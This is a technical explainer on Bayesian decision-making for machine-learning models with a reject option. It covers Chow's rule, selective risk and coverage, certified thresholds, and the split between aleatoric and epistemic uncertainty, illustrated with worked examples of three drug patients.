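# Bayesian decisions under model uncertainty and when a model should abstain

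## Predicting with the option not to answer

Bayesian decision theory is a method for choosing an action when its consequences depend on something unknown. The decision-maker assigns a probability to each possible state of the world and a loss to each action in each state, then takes the action with the lowest average loss. Machine learning involves many decisions of this kind. A predictive model receives an input, such as a medical scan or a loan application, and predicts something that nobody has yet observed. Most models return a prediction for every input, even when the prediction is little better than a guess.

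A model with a reject option can decline to answer by returning a special symbol instead of a prediction. Declining to predict, at a stated penalty, is usually called abstention. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) traces research on the idea to 1970 and describes two situations that call for it. In ambiguity rejection, the model cannot recover the right relation between input and outcome in some region, either because the same input can lead to different outcomes or because the true relation lies outside the family of models under consideration. In novelty rejection, the input is unlike anything in the training data. For example, a model may be unsure about one patient because the response to a drug is a matter of chance, and about another because nobody has studied the population that patient comes from. A central question in the theory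 of abstention is whether the decision should depend on the source of the doubt or only on its total amount.

### Losses, models and predictions

*Scalable Decisions using a Bayesian Decision-Theoretic Approach* (2026) explains Bayesian decisions with the example of an organisation that has tested a new policy and must either launch it or roll it back. The organisation needs a list of possible decisions, some information about the policy's effects, and a loss function, which measures how bad each decision would be for each possible effect. If it knew the true effects, it would pick the decision with the lower loss. Because its experiments provide only imperfect evidence, it averages each decision's loss over the possible effects, weighted by their probability given the data, and compares the averages.

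The loss function ℓ(y, a) gives the loss from taking action a when the outcome is y. For a yes-or-no prediction, the simplest choice is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. For a numerical prediction, squared error is common. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) argues that the analysis should start from the decision and its loss, since the loss determines how to measure uncertainty. Under squared error, a forecaster who gives her best estimate expects a loss equal to the variance of her beliefs. If she must state probabilities under a logarithmic loss, she expects a loss equal to their entropy, the measure of spread used in information theory. Two forecasters with the same beliefs but different loss functions can therefore both be right to report different amounts of uncertainty.

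The probabilities come from models. A model in this sense is one complete account of how outcomes depend on inputs: given a parameter θ, it assigns a probability p(y | x, θ) to each outcome y for an input x. Usually several values of θ are plausible, and uncertainty about which of them describes the world is model uncertainty. A Bayesian begins with a *prior*, p(θ), which gives each candidate a weight before any data arrive. She then sees training data D, a list of past inputs with their outcomes. She multiplies each weight by the probability that the candidate gave to those data, and rescales the weights so that they sum to one. The result is the *posterior*:

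p(θ | D) ∝ p(D | θ) · p(θ)

To predict a new outcome she does not have to pick a winner. She averages the predictions of all the candidates, each in proportion to its posterior weight, and obtains the *posterior predictive*:

p(y | x, D) = Σ_θ p(y | x, θ) · p(θ | D)

An integral replaces the sum where θ varies continuously. The Bayesian prediction is the answer with the lowest expected loss under this distribution.

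Much of machine learning does not average over models. Maximum-likelihood training selects the single θ that fits the data best, and the resulting program predicts as if that θ were the truth. Franc and Paplham (2025), in *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*, point out that model uncertainty vanishes under suitable conditions as the data grow, but that this kind of training gives no measure of it when data are scarce. The Bayesian average is optimal relative to the decision-maker's beliefs, but Bickford Smith and colleagues stress that this does not guarantee that the beliefs match reality. A Bayes-optimal decision can be poor if the prior is bad or the set of candidate models omits the true one.

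### Three patients

Very different states of knowledge can produce the same prediction. For example, a model might have to predict whether each of three patients would respond to a drug, and the posterior predictive probability of a response might be 2/3 for all three.

Patient A has a well-studied condition. Every plausible model gives her a 2/3 chance of responding, so it makes no difference to her which model is right. Patient B will respond if she carries a particular gene variant and won't otherwise. She has not had the genetic test, and the probability that she carries the variant is 2/3. The unknown θ in her case is her genotype. For patient C, two models fit the existing data equally well, but one puts her chance of responding at 7/12 and the other at 3/4.

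| Patient | Chance of response under each candidate | Posterior weight of each candidate | Posterior predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2/3 under all | any | 2/3 |
| B | 1 (carrier) or 0 (non-carrier) | 2/3 and 1/3 | 2/3 |
| C | 7/12 or 3/4 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 2/3 |

Patients A and B are adapted from an example in *From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021), in which two observers predict the tosses of a coin. One is sure that the coin lands heads with probability 2/3. The other thinks there is a 2/3 chance that it always lands heads and a 1/3 chance that it always lands tails. They make the same forecast for a single toss, but the first gives three tails in a row a probability of 1/27 and the second gives it 1/3. The patients would differ in the same way if each took the drug three times, with a fixed chance of responding and no other link between the occasions. The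 probability of no response at all would be about 0.037 for A, 0.044 for C and 0.333 for B.

New data also affect the three cases differently. Suppose another patient just like C takes the drug and responds. The model that put the chance at 3/4 predicted this better, so its weight rises from 1/2 to 9/16 while the other model's falls to 7/16, and the posterior predictive for C moves from 0.667 to 0.677. A response from a patient just like A would change nothing, because every candidate model gave it the same probability. In standard terms, A's uncertainty is irreducible (aleatoric), B's is reducible (epistemic), and C has some of each.

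### Posteriors in neural networks

The average over two candidate models is a short sum. In a neural network, θ stands for the weights, which can number in the billions, and nobody can compute the average over them exactly. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, review the substitutes. One is to train several networks separately from random starting weights and average their predicted probabilities. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, recommended five networks and presented the method as an alternative to Bayesian ones, though later researchers have interpreted it as approximate Bayesian averaging. Another substitute uses dropout, a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units of the network. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout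 as a Bayesian Approximation*, keep dropout on at test time, run the same input through the network repeatedly and average the results, treating each run as a draw from an approximate posterior. The Laplace approximation, which Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021) made easier to apply to modern networks in *Laplace Redux*, places a Gaussian distribution around the trained weights. The Gaussian is narrower in directions where a small change would worsen the fit more. *Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice Estimation* (2026) explains a newer method that has no explicit posterior over θ. Developers train a "prior-data fitted network" once, on synthetic datasets that number in the millions according to *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026). The network then takes a new dataset as input and returns an approximation to p(y | x, D) in a single pass. For each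 of the three patients it would return 2/3, without showing which candidate models that probability came from.

### Abstaining as one more action

Nothing in the Bayesian recipe requires every action to be a prediction. The decision-maker can add "abstain" to the list, provided that she gives it a loss. Franc and Paplham do this by extending the loss function:

ℓ^ε(y, a) = ℓ(y, a) if a is a prediction, and ε if a is "abstain"

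The loss for abstaining, ε, is in the same units as the loss for a wrong answer and does not depend on the outcome. For the three patients, let a wrong prediction have a loss of 1, a right one 0 and an abstention 0.35.

| Action | Loss if she responds | Loss if she does not | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict a response | 0 | 1 | 0.333 |
| Predict no response | 1 | 0 | 0.667 |
| Abstain | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

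The table is the same for A, B and C. Predicting a response has the lowest expected loss, by less than 0.02, and abstaining would have a lower expected loss at any ε below 1/3.

The meaning of ε depends on the application. *Learning with Rejection* mentions the cost of additional medical tests and the cost of routing a caller from an automated telephone system to a customer representative. The two kinds of mistake can also carry different penalties. *Differentially Private Tests of Fisher's Sharp Null Hypothesis for Binary Outcomes* (2025), which covers statistical tests on data to which analysts have added noise for privacy, gives an example with a penalty of 0.2 for one wrong verdict, 0.5 for the opposite one, and 0.1 for abstaining. If the penalty for abstaining were larger than the penalty for the less serious mistake, abstaining would never be the best choice, because risking that mistake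 would always have a lower expected penalty.

Sometimes nobody can set a penalty for abstaining, so a limit on how often the model may abstain is used instead. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) distinguishes this approach, called selective classification, from rejection with a fixed penalty. *Bayesian Best-Arm Identification with Abstention* (2026) applies a similar limit to finding the best of several options after a set number of trials. The learner is scored on the probability of an undetected error, which means recommending an inferior option when it could have abstained.

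### Refusing, investigating and deferring

The loss from a model's failure to answer depends on what happens next. If the model simply refuses and nothing more is done to get an answer, the decision-maker incurs a loss of ε and falls back on some default. For patient A, that might mean her clinic keeps her on the standard treatment.

Gathering information postpones the answer. The decision-maker pays for a test, updates the posterior on the result, and faces the same choice again with refusal still available. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) puts these options into one formula, for a software agent that must decide whether to act on something in its stored memory. In simplified form:

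V = min { R, ε, min over tests q of [ C(q) + expected V after q ] }

R is the expected loss of acting now, and C(q) is the cost of test q. V is the lowest expected cost available. It appears on both sides of the equation because the agent decides again after each test. The process must stop once the budget or the list of tests runs out. The full version also has safety limits that forbid the agent to act when the chance of a large loss exceeds a set bound, even if acting has the lowest expected cost.

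A genetic test would settle the question for patient B. No test would help with patient A, because her chance is 2/3 under every plausible model. For patient C, the useful evidence would come from treating more people like her.

Medical diagnosis involves long chains of such choices. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into a benchmark for physicians and AI systems. The diagnostician starts with a two- or three-sentence summary and at each turn may ask about the patient's history or examination, order a test, or commit to a diagnosis, which ends the case. Each visit costs $300, and most test prices come from the price list of a large US health system. The benchmark doesn't let the diagnostician decline to answer. The diagnostician must weigh the risk of an error from stopping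 early against the cost of more visits and tests.

A model that defers passes the case to a person or another system, whose errors then count toward the total loss. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) studies a model that either predicts or outputs PASS, which leaves the decision to an outside decision-maker. Ordinary rejection adds a fixed penalty for each PASS, whereas deferral adds ℓ(y, h), where h is the outside decision, plus a further penalty if the decision-maker's time is counted. Ordinary rejection is therefore the special case of deferral in which the outsider's loss is the same on every case. That loss may be roughly constant when a post office hands doubtful zip codes to a clerk, an example from Gal and Ghahramani, if the clerk reads nearly all of them correctly.

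A doctor who takes the cases a model passes on may have information that the model lacks, but will also be better at some cases than at others. Madras and colleagues imagine a model that detects melanoma but is often wrong about a non-pigmented form of the disease. If the doctor is even less accurate on that form, the model should answer those cases despite its uncertainty and pass on more of the illnesses that the doctor knows well.

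## The cost rule for abstaining

When abstaining has a fixed cost, the best policy is to answer every case whose expected loss is no larger than that cost and abstain on the rest. This policy is usually called Chow's rule, after Chow (1970), who set it out in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*.

### Deriving the rule

Suppose first that the decision-maker knows the true probabilities p(y | x). For each input x she can find the prediction with the lowest expected loss. Call that loss r(x):

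r(x) = min over predictions a of Σ_y p(y | x) · ℓ(y, a)

If she answers, she can do no better than r(x). If she abstains, she loses ε. Let s(x) be 1 for the inputs she answers and 0 for the inputs she refuses. Her overall expected loss is then

average over x of [ s(x) · r(x) + (1 − s(x)) · ε ]

Her choice on one input has no effect on her loss on another, so she can minimise the bracket separately for each x. It is smallest with s(x) = 1 when r(x) is below ε, and with s(x) = 0 when r(x) is above ε. When the two are equal, either choice has the same loss. This gives Chow's rule:

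answer if r(x) ≤ ε, otherwise abstain

According to *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023), Chow considered only the 0-1 loss, and later authors extended the rule to other losses. Under 0-1 loss, the best prediction is the most probable class, and r(x) is the probability that this class is wrong. The model should therefore abstain when the highest class probability is below 1 − ε. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives a two-class example with a cost of 0.2, in which the model answers only if one class has a probability above 0.8. The decision is the same whether that probability is 0.88 or 0.96. With two classes, the model should never abstain if the cost is 0.5 or more, because the more probable class is wrong at most half the time.

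In practice the decision-maker has to estimate the probabilities. The Bayesian version of the rule replaces p(y | x) with the posterior predictive p(y | x, D). Franc and Paplham write T(x, D) for the expected loss of the best prediction under that distribution and call it the total uncertainty. The derivation goes through unchanged:

answer if T(x, D) ≤ ε, otherwise abstain

Under 0-1 loss, T is one minus the highest predictive probability. Franc and Paplham also derive a rule that uses only the reducible part of T, but this rule minimises a different loss.

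Patients A, B and C all have a T of 1/3, so the model should answer for all three at ε = 0.35. At ε = 0.2 it should refuse for all three, which lowers the expected loss by 0.133 per patient compared with answering. Patient B's genetic test doesn't affect these decisions because the model can only answer or refuse.

### When one mistake is worse than the other

Now suppose the drug is toxic, so wrongly predicting a response has a loss of 3, while missing a patient who would have responded still has a loss of 1. If p is the probability of a response, predicting a response has expected loss 3(1 − p), and predicting no response has expected loss p. The table compares the two sets of losses at ε = 0.35.

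| | Either mistake has a loss of 1 | A false "response" has a loss of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss of predicting a response at p = 2/3 | 0.333 | 1.000 |
| Expected loss of predicting no response at p = 2/3 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Loss of abstaining | 0.350 | 0.350 |
| Predict a response if p is at least | 0.650 | 0.883 |
| Predict no response if p is at most | 0.350 | 0.350 |

The upper threshold rises from 0.650 to 0.883 and the lower one stays the same. All three patients now fall between the two, so the model should abstain on them. If it had to answer, it should predict no response, even though a response is twice as likely.

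Only the ratios between the losses matter, since multiplying all of them by ten changes no decision. Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, write the confidence threshold for answering as 1 − C_r/C_e when all errors are equally bad, where C_r is the cost of sending a case to a human reviewer and C_e is the cost of an error. If an error costs as much as ten reviews, the model should answer when its confidence is above 0.9.

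This threshold works well only if the model's probabilities are accurate. Brom and Weigang tested it on two models that choose among options described in text, using requests in Portuguese. When an error counted as much as ten reviews, the commercial model Jev had an average cost of 0.248 reviews per item, close to the 0.234 achieved by tuning the threshold on held-out data. The open model Laya was poorly calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence did not match how often it was right. Its cost was 0.99, about the same as sending every item to a reviewer. Rescaling its confidence on held-out data reduced the cost to 0.79. When an error counted as much as 100 reviews, Laya's cost was 3.04 before rescaling and 1.28 after, so reviewing every item would have had a lower cost in both cases. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no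 longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

### Cost, capped risk and required coverage

An organisation that cannot put a price on abstaining can set a different kind of target. Franc and colleagues compare three formulations:

- Fixed cost: minimise the expected loss when each abstention has a loss of ε.
- Capped risk: answer as many cases as possible while keeping the selective risk, the average loss on answered cases, at or below a limit λ.
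- Required coverage: make the selective risk as low as possible while answering at least a share ω of cases.

For example, a model's cases might fall into five groups of equal size, each with its own probability of error. The model answers the easiest group first and continues in order of increasing difficulty.

| Last group answered | Probability of error in that group | Coverage | Selective risk | Wrong answers as a share of all cases |
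|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 20% | 0.02 | 0.004 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 40% | 0.03 | 0.012 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 60% | 0.06 | 0.036 |
| 4 | 0.22 | 80% | 0.10 | 0.080 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 100% | 0.16 | 0.160 |

With ε = 0.2, the model answers groups 1 to 3. With a cap of 0.10 on selective risk instead, it also answers group 4, even though that group's probability of error is more than twice the cap, because the cap applies to the average over all answered cases. Requiring 80% coverage also means the model answers groups 1 to 4.

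Franc and colleagues prove that the three formulations share one form of optimal strategy: make the Bayes prediction, answer when r(x) is below some threshold, and refuse when it is above. For any set of answered cases, switching to the Bayes prediction leaves coverage the same and cannot raise the selective risk. If a strategy answers some high-risk cases while refusing an equal number of lower-risk ones, swapping the two sets leaves coverage the same and reduces the selective risk. The best strategy therefore answers the lowest-risk cases first and continues in order of risk until it reaches its limit.

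That limit can fall in the middle of a group. With a cap of 0.08, answering groups 1 to 3 leaves room to spare, since their selective risk is 0.06, but adding all of group 4 would raise it to 0.10. The model should answer a random fraction τ of group 4, chosen to meet the cap exactly:

(0.036 + 0.2τ × 0.22) / (0.6 + 0.2τ) = 0.08

The solution is τ = 3/7, which raises coverage from 60% to about 69%. Similarly, a required coverage of 70% means answering half of group 4 at random. The fixed-cost formulation never needs randomisation, because answering and refusing have the same expected loss when r(x) = ε. None of the three formulations needs randomisation when risk varies so finely that almost no cases fall exactly at the threshold.

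The targets share a form, but they can lead to different decisions when the mix of cases changes. With the mix in the table, a cap of 0.10 matches any ε between 0.22 and 0.40. If 75 more group 1 cases arrived for every 100 existing ones, the model could answer every case, including those in group 5, which it gets wrong 40% of the time, and still have a selective risk of exactly 0.10. With a fixed ε of 0.3, it would still refuse group 5.

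The formulations also require different information. For a cap or a coverage requirement, a score that ranks cases correctly by risk is enough, and held-out data can supply the cut-off. A fixed cost requires knowing the value of r(x), or at least whether it is above or below ε.

### Risk-coverage curves

Plotting selective risk against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve, which shows every trade-off available from one model and one confidence score. Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it, and a smaller area is better. Franc and colleagues interpret this area as the expected selective risk if someone picked the required coverage uniformly at random. A common discrete version averages the selective risk over all the steps, which for the table gives (0.02 + 0.03 + 0.06 + 0.10 + 0.16) / 5 = 0.074. Refusing cases at random would leave the risk at 0.16 whatever the coverage.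 *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) uses random refusal as the baseline for models that identify molecules from mass spectra.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, object that the area gives too much weight to confident mistakes. Suppose a model makes ten predictions and the most confident one is its only error. Its error rate is 1 when it answers only that case, 1/2 when it answers the top two, 1/3 when it answers the top three, and so on. Moving the error from first place to second lowers the area by 0.1, but moving it from ninth to tenth lowers it by only 0.011. Traub and colleagues propose averaging the share of all cases that the model answers wrongly, which is the last column of the table. Each move down the ranking then lowers the score by 0.01. In their benchmark of 13 confidence scores,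 this change substantially altered how the scores ranked on five of six datasets.

Chow also measured errors as a share of all cases, and the table illustrates the relation he found. Raising coverage from 60% to 80% adds errors equal to 0.044 of all cases. Dividing that by the added coverage, 0.20, gives 0.22, the probability of error in the added group. The errors at any threshold therefore follow from how the refusal rate changes as the threshold moves. If the model's probabilities are right, its error rate can be calculated without knowing any true outcomes.

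### Setting a threshold from held-out data

Neural networks rarely provide probabilities that reliable, so a developer usually has to check a confidence threshold against labelled examples. The lowest threshold at which the error rate on those examples meets the target has often passed partly by chance, so the error rate on new data may exceed the target. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) accounts for this with a method called selection with guaranteed risk.

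They start with a trained classifier, a confidence score, m labelled examples, a target risk r* and an acceptable probability of failure δ. The algorithm sorts the examples by confidence and tries a threshold in the middle. Suppose n examples pass and the classifier gets k of them wrong. The algorithm computes an upper bound b, the error rate at which k or fewer mistakes among n would be very unlikely:

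Σ from j = 0 to k of C(n, j) · b^j · (1 − b)^(n − j) = δ / ⌈log₂ m⌉

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j examples out of n. If b is below r*, the algorithm tries a lower threshold. Otherwise, it tries a higher one. Halving the range each time takes ⌈log₂ m⌉ tries. Dividing δ by that number allows for the chance that any one of the bounds is wrong. The true selective risk is no higher than the final bound with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the labelled examples.

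Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, with a network that was wrong on about 6.5% of them. They set δ to 0.001 and used about 5,000 labelled images to choose the threshold. For a target risk of 1%, the network answered 78.6% of separate test images, and 0.92% of its answers were wrong. For a target of 5%, it answered 96.0%, and 4.86% of its answers were wrong.

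Such guarantees are harder to obtain from small samples. Even for a single threshold and δ = 0.05, supporting a 5% error limit takes at least 59 accepted examples with no mistakes, and a 1% limit takes at least 299. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) compared five confidence scores on CIFAR-10 using a similar bound that covered 315 candidate rules at once. With 250 labelled images, two of the scores had no threshold that could be certified at a 5% error rate. With 1,000, the best score let the model answer 84.8% of test images with an observed error rate of 2.05%, so the model abstained more often than the 5% target required.

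Brom and Weigang measured what happens without such a bound. They treated a set of items as the whole population, drew thousands of labelled samples from it, and counted how often the chosen threshold fell short of the target accuracy. The obvious method failed in clearly more than 5% of draws in 147 of 190 evaluations. Learn then Test, which starts from the strictest threshold and relaxes it until a statistical test fails, stayed within its limit in all 190 but answered fewer items. When Jev had to be 99% accurate on Portuguese requests, the obvious method answered 848 items per 1,000 on average but missed the target in 39% of draws. Learn then Test answered 338 and missed it in 1.4%, and Geifman and El-Yaniv's method answered 156 and missed it in 0.2%.

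All these guarantees assume that the labelled examples and future cases are independent draws from the same population, and that the developer fixed the classifier and its confidence score beforehand. When Brom and Weigang chose a threshold for Jev on English requests and applied it to 51 other language settings, the guarantee of 95% accuracy held in only eight. Some guarantees that held on clean text also failed on text with ordinary typing errors.

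Even without any such change, the guarantee covers only the average over answered cases. A model can meet a 5% error limit overall and still be wrong far more often for patients with a rare condition. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), which covers object detection from laser scans, describes partial remedies. Choosing a separate threshold for each subgroup gives each one a guarantee, but that guarantee is uninformative for subgroups with little data. If only the mix of inputs has changed, reweighting the labelled examples to match the new mix restores the guarantee.

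### Choosing the cost of abstaining

The cost of abstaining, ε, has to come from outside the statistics. When abstaining leads to a human review, the reviewer's time is a starting point, but someone still has to decide how many reviews an avoided error is worth. Brom and Weigang argue that whoever is accountable for the process should make this decision. In other settings, the marking scheme sets the cost, as in an exam that deducts points for wrong answers but not for blanks. The same kind of scoring has been proposed for testing language models.

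Often the cost of abstaining is not obvious. Geifman and El-Yaniv give the example of an autopilot that hands control back to the driver, and Franc and colleagues mention cases in which errors and refusals are measured in different physical units. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) avoids the problem by limiting the refusal rates.

A limit of that kind still implies how many reviews it is worth doing to avoid one error. In the five-group example, lowering coverage from 100% to 80% takes 2.5 reviews per error avoided. Lowering it from 80% to 60% adds 200 reviews per 1,000 cases and prevents 44 wrong answers, or about 4.5 reviews per error avoided. An organisation that settles on 80% is acting as if avoiding an error were worth between 2.5 and 4.5 reviews. If its staff think a wrong answer is as bad as 20 reviews, the coverage requirement is too high.

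A more basic objection is that a single ε treats every refusal as equally harmful. A patient who can safely wait a week loses little if the model declines to answer, while one who needs treatment within the hour may lose a lot. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) allows for this with a cost c(x) that depends on the input. Chow's rule still applies because its derivation already treats each input separately, so the model answers if T(x, D) is at most c(x). Suppose T is 1/3 for both patients, and refusing costs 0.1 for the one who can wait and 0.6 for the urgent one. The model then refuses the first and answers the second. The three formulations are no longer equivalent, because the total loss now depends on the cost of refusing each particular case, which selective risk and coverage leave out. A model that only has to meet a cap on selective risk would treat the two patients alike.

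The loss from abstaining can also depend on the unknown outcome. Suppose patient A's clinic keeps her on the standard treatment whenever the model abstains or predicts no response. Abstaining then has the same consequences as predicting no response. With equal losses for the two mistakes, its expected loss is 0.667, twice that of predicting a response. An ε of 0.2 makes sense for her only if abstaining leads to something better than staying on the standard treatment.

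## Reducible and irreducible uncertainty

Chow's rule uses only the total expected loss, T, which is the same for patients A, B and C. The three cases still differ because a genetic test would settle the question for patient B and nothing would settle it for patient A. Researchers describe this difference by splitting T into a reducible part and an irreducible part. The size of each part depends on the loss function, the inputs the clinic records, the models it considers and the data it could collect.

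### From risk analysis to machine learning

*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) traces the distinction to risk analysis and reliability engineering. The earliest source it cites for the distinction is a 1996 paper by Hora. A safety assessment from the same year for the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a US nuclear waste repository, separated the two kinds of uncertainty. The aleatory (aleatoric) uncertainty came from disruptions that might occur at the site over 10,000 years, while the epistemic uncertainty came from inputs to the calculation that the analysts could not determine precisely (*Characterization of subjective uncertainty in the 1996 performance assessment*).

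Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, pragmatically defined uncertainty as epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory if she does not. They also warned that epistemic uncertainty can make events dependent on each other. For example, if engineers do not know the strength of a batch of steel, the beams made from it are more likely to fail together than their separate failure rates would suggest, because a weak batch would weaken them all. The same dependence makes three failed treatments in a row far more likely for patient B than for patient A.

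Senge, Bösner and colleagues (2014), in *Reliable Classification*, brought the distinction between reducible and irreducible uncertainty into machine learning with a method they tested on data about patients with chest pain. They argued that the distinction matters most when a decision can wait. A doctor who knows her doubt comes from unfamiliarity with a disease can consult the literature or ask a colleague. The posterior predictive distribution does not show the source of the doubt, because it averages over the models.

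Their own measure counts an outcome as plausible to the extent that some model both fits the data well and gives that outcome a high probability, which avoids averaging. Epistemic uncertainty is the degree to which both outcomes are plausible, and aleatoric uncertainty is the degree to which neither is. When posterior weights measure fit, patient B has an epistemic uncertainty of 0.5 and patients A and C have none. Patient C has none because neither of her models puts the chance of no response above one half.

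*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, a survey by Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), made the distinction widely known in the field. One of its examples compares a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person who speaks no Swahili may be equally unsure about both, but checking a dictionary would settle only the second.

*What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) is the best-known early treatment of this distinction in deep learning. Their network returns a prediction and an estimate of the noise around it, and they run it many times with dropout switched on. The variance of the predictions across runs measures the epistemic part, and the average noise estimate measures the aleatoric part. In street scenes, the aleatoric part was high at the edges of objects and for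 distant objects. When the network failed to recognise a footpath, only the epistemic part was high. Kendall and Gal described epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty that can be "explained away given enough data", a definition that later authors have disputed.

### Splitting the expected loss

The split can start from any loss function. Let a* be the best prediction under the posterior predictive, and let a_θ be the best prediction for someone who knows θ. Then, for an input x,

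T = Σ_θ p(θ | D) Σ_y p(y | x, θ) · ℓ(y, a*)

A = Σ_θ p(θ | D) Σ_y p(y | x, θ) · ℓ(y, a_θ)

E = T − A

T is also the total in Chow's rule. A is the loss a forecaster would expect if she were going to learn θ, but not the outcome, before predicting. Regret is the extra loss from not knowing θ, and E is its expected value. E cannot be negative, because a_θ does at least as well as a* whenever θ is true. E is also the most that learning θ could reduce the expected loss of someone who has to predict.

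Three common losses give three versions of the split:

- **Log loss.** The forecaster states a probability for each outcome and loses −log₂ of the probability she gave to the one that happened. T is the entropy of the posterior predictive, and A is the average entropy of the candidate models' predictions. E is the mutual information between y and θ, the average number of bits that learning θ would reveal about y.
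- **Squared error.** T is the variance of the outcome, A is the average variance within each model, and E is the variance of the models' mean predictions.
- **0-1 loss.** T is one minus the highest probability in the posterior predictive. A is the same quantity calculated for each model separately and then averaged, and E is the difference.

Gillis and Trappenberg describe the log-loss version as standard for selective prediction, for choosing which examples to label and for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

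For patient C, one model puts the chance of a response at 7/12, with an entropy of 0.980 bits, and the other puts it at 3/4, with an entropy of 0.811 bits. The average entropy is 0.896 bits. The posterior predictive of 2/3 has an entropy of 0.918 bits, so knowing the right model would remove only about 0.023 bits of uncertainty. Each patient's cells in the table below show the irreducible part plus the reducible part. For squared error, a response counts as 1 and no response as 0.

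| Loss | Total for each patient | Patient A | Patient B | Patient C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss (bits) | 0.9183 | 0.9183 + 0 | 0 + 0.9183 | 0.8956 + 0.0227 |
| Squared error | 0.2222 | 0.2222 + 0 | 0 + 0.2222 | 0.2153 + 0.0069 |
| 0-1 loss | 0.3333 | 0.3333 + 0 | 0 + 0.3333 | 0.3333 + 0 |

Patients A and B are at opposite extremes under every loss. Patient C has some reducible uncertainty under the first two losses and none under the third. A response is the more likely outcome under both of her models, so someone who learned which model was right would still predict a response and would be wrong just as often. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, point out that E under 0-1 loss measures only disagreement about the most likely class. It can be zero when the models disagree about the probabilities.

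Changing the penalties can make patient C's uncertainty reducible again, even if the clinic's beliefs about her stay the same. Suppose that wrongly predicting a response has a loss of 2 and missing one has a loss of 1. At a probability of 2/3, both predictions have an expected loss of 0.667. If the chance is really 7/12, the better prediction is no response, with an expected loss of 0.583. If it is really 3/4, the better prediction is a response, with an expected loss of 0.5. A is the average of these two losses, 0.542, and E is 0.125 because knowing the right model would now affect the prediction.

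### What counts as irreducible

The uncertainty about patient B's response is reducible only because somebody has discovered the gene. If nobody had, the clinic would know only that about two thirds of people with her condition respond. With enough past cases, every plausible model would give her a 2/3 chance of responding, and her column in the table would match patient A's. Patient A's response may also depend on something that nobody has yet thought to measure.

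Hüllermeier and Waegeman make the same point with two classes that overlap when the data contain one feature but separate cleanly when a second is added. Recording more features tends to lower aleatoric uncertainty and raise epistemic uncertainty, since a model with more inputs needs more data to fit. For instance, a clinic that starts recording the gene has to learn the response rate separately for carriers and non-carriers, with fewer past patients in each group.

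The split between reducible and irreducible uncertainty also depends on which models the analyst considers. Senge and colleagues describe a set of points that a straight line can divide into two classes. Every straight line that fits the data puts a particular new point in the same class, so there is no epistemic uncertainty about it. If the analyst also allows curved boundaries, some that fit the same data put the new point in the other class. An analyst can therefore reduce the calculated epistemic uncertainty just by considering fewer models. Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that learning methods usually assume the right model is among those considered, and that measuring doubt about this assumption is very difficult.

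In the National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty*, a US expert panel compared two ways to model earthquakes at a site in the eastern United States. One treats earthquakes as random events spread evenly over a region. The other represents individual faults whose number, position and stress are uncertain. Because geologists know little about those faults, both models give about the same total uncertainty and the same average hazard, but the epistemic part is much larger in the second. The panel concluded that the classification is ambiguous unless one accepts that all uncertainty is fundamentally epistemic. The statisticians de Finetti and DeGroot held that view, according to the committee whose work the panel was reviewing.

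Engineers still use both categories, but they do not treat them as independent. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* (Li, Valdebenito and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of wind loads on a building. The wind is random, but engineers estimate how random it is from past measurements, so their model of the aleatory part has epistemic uncertainty.

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, makes the most direct challenge to the word "reducible" by proving that two common definitions of epistemic uncertainty contradict each other. One defines it as mutual information, and the other as whatever uncertainty more training data would remove.

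A drug trial that enrols only adults gives a version of Young's counterexample. Half of the adults respond, purely by chance. In children the drug works either always or never, with even odds, and the adult results provide no information about which. For a child's response, the total uncertainty T is one bit and the aleatoric uncertainty A is zero, so the mutual information is one bit. Enrolling more adults would not change this, but treating a single child would reduce the mutual information to zero.

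If 1% of participants were children, more data from the same trial would settle the matter, but slowly. The expected value of E after n participants would be 0.99ⁿ bits, or 0.37 after 100 participants and 0.05 after 300. Young shows that the amount of data required is inversely proportional to the share of cases from the missing group.

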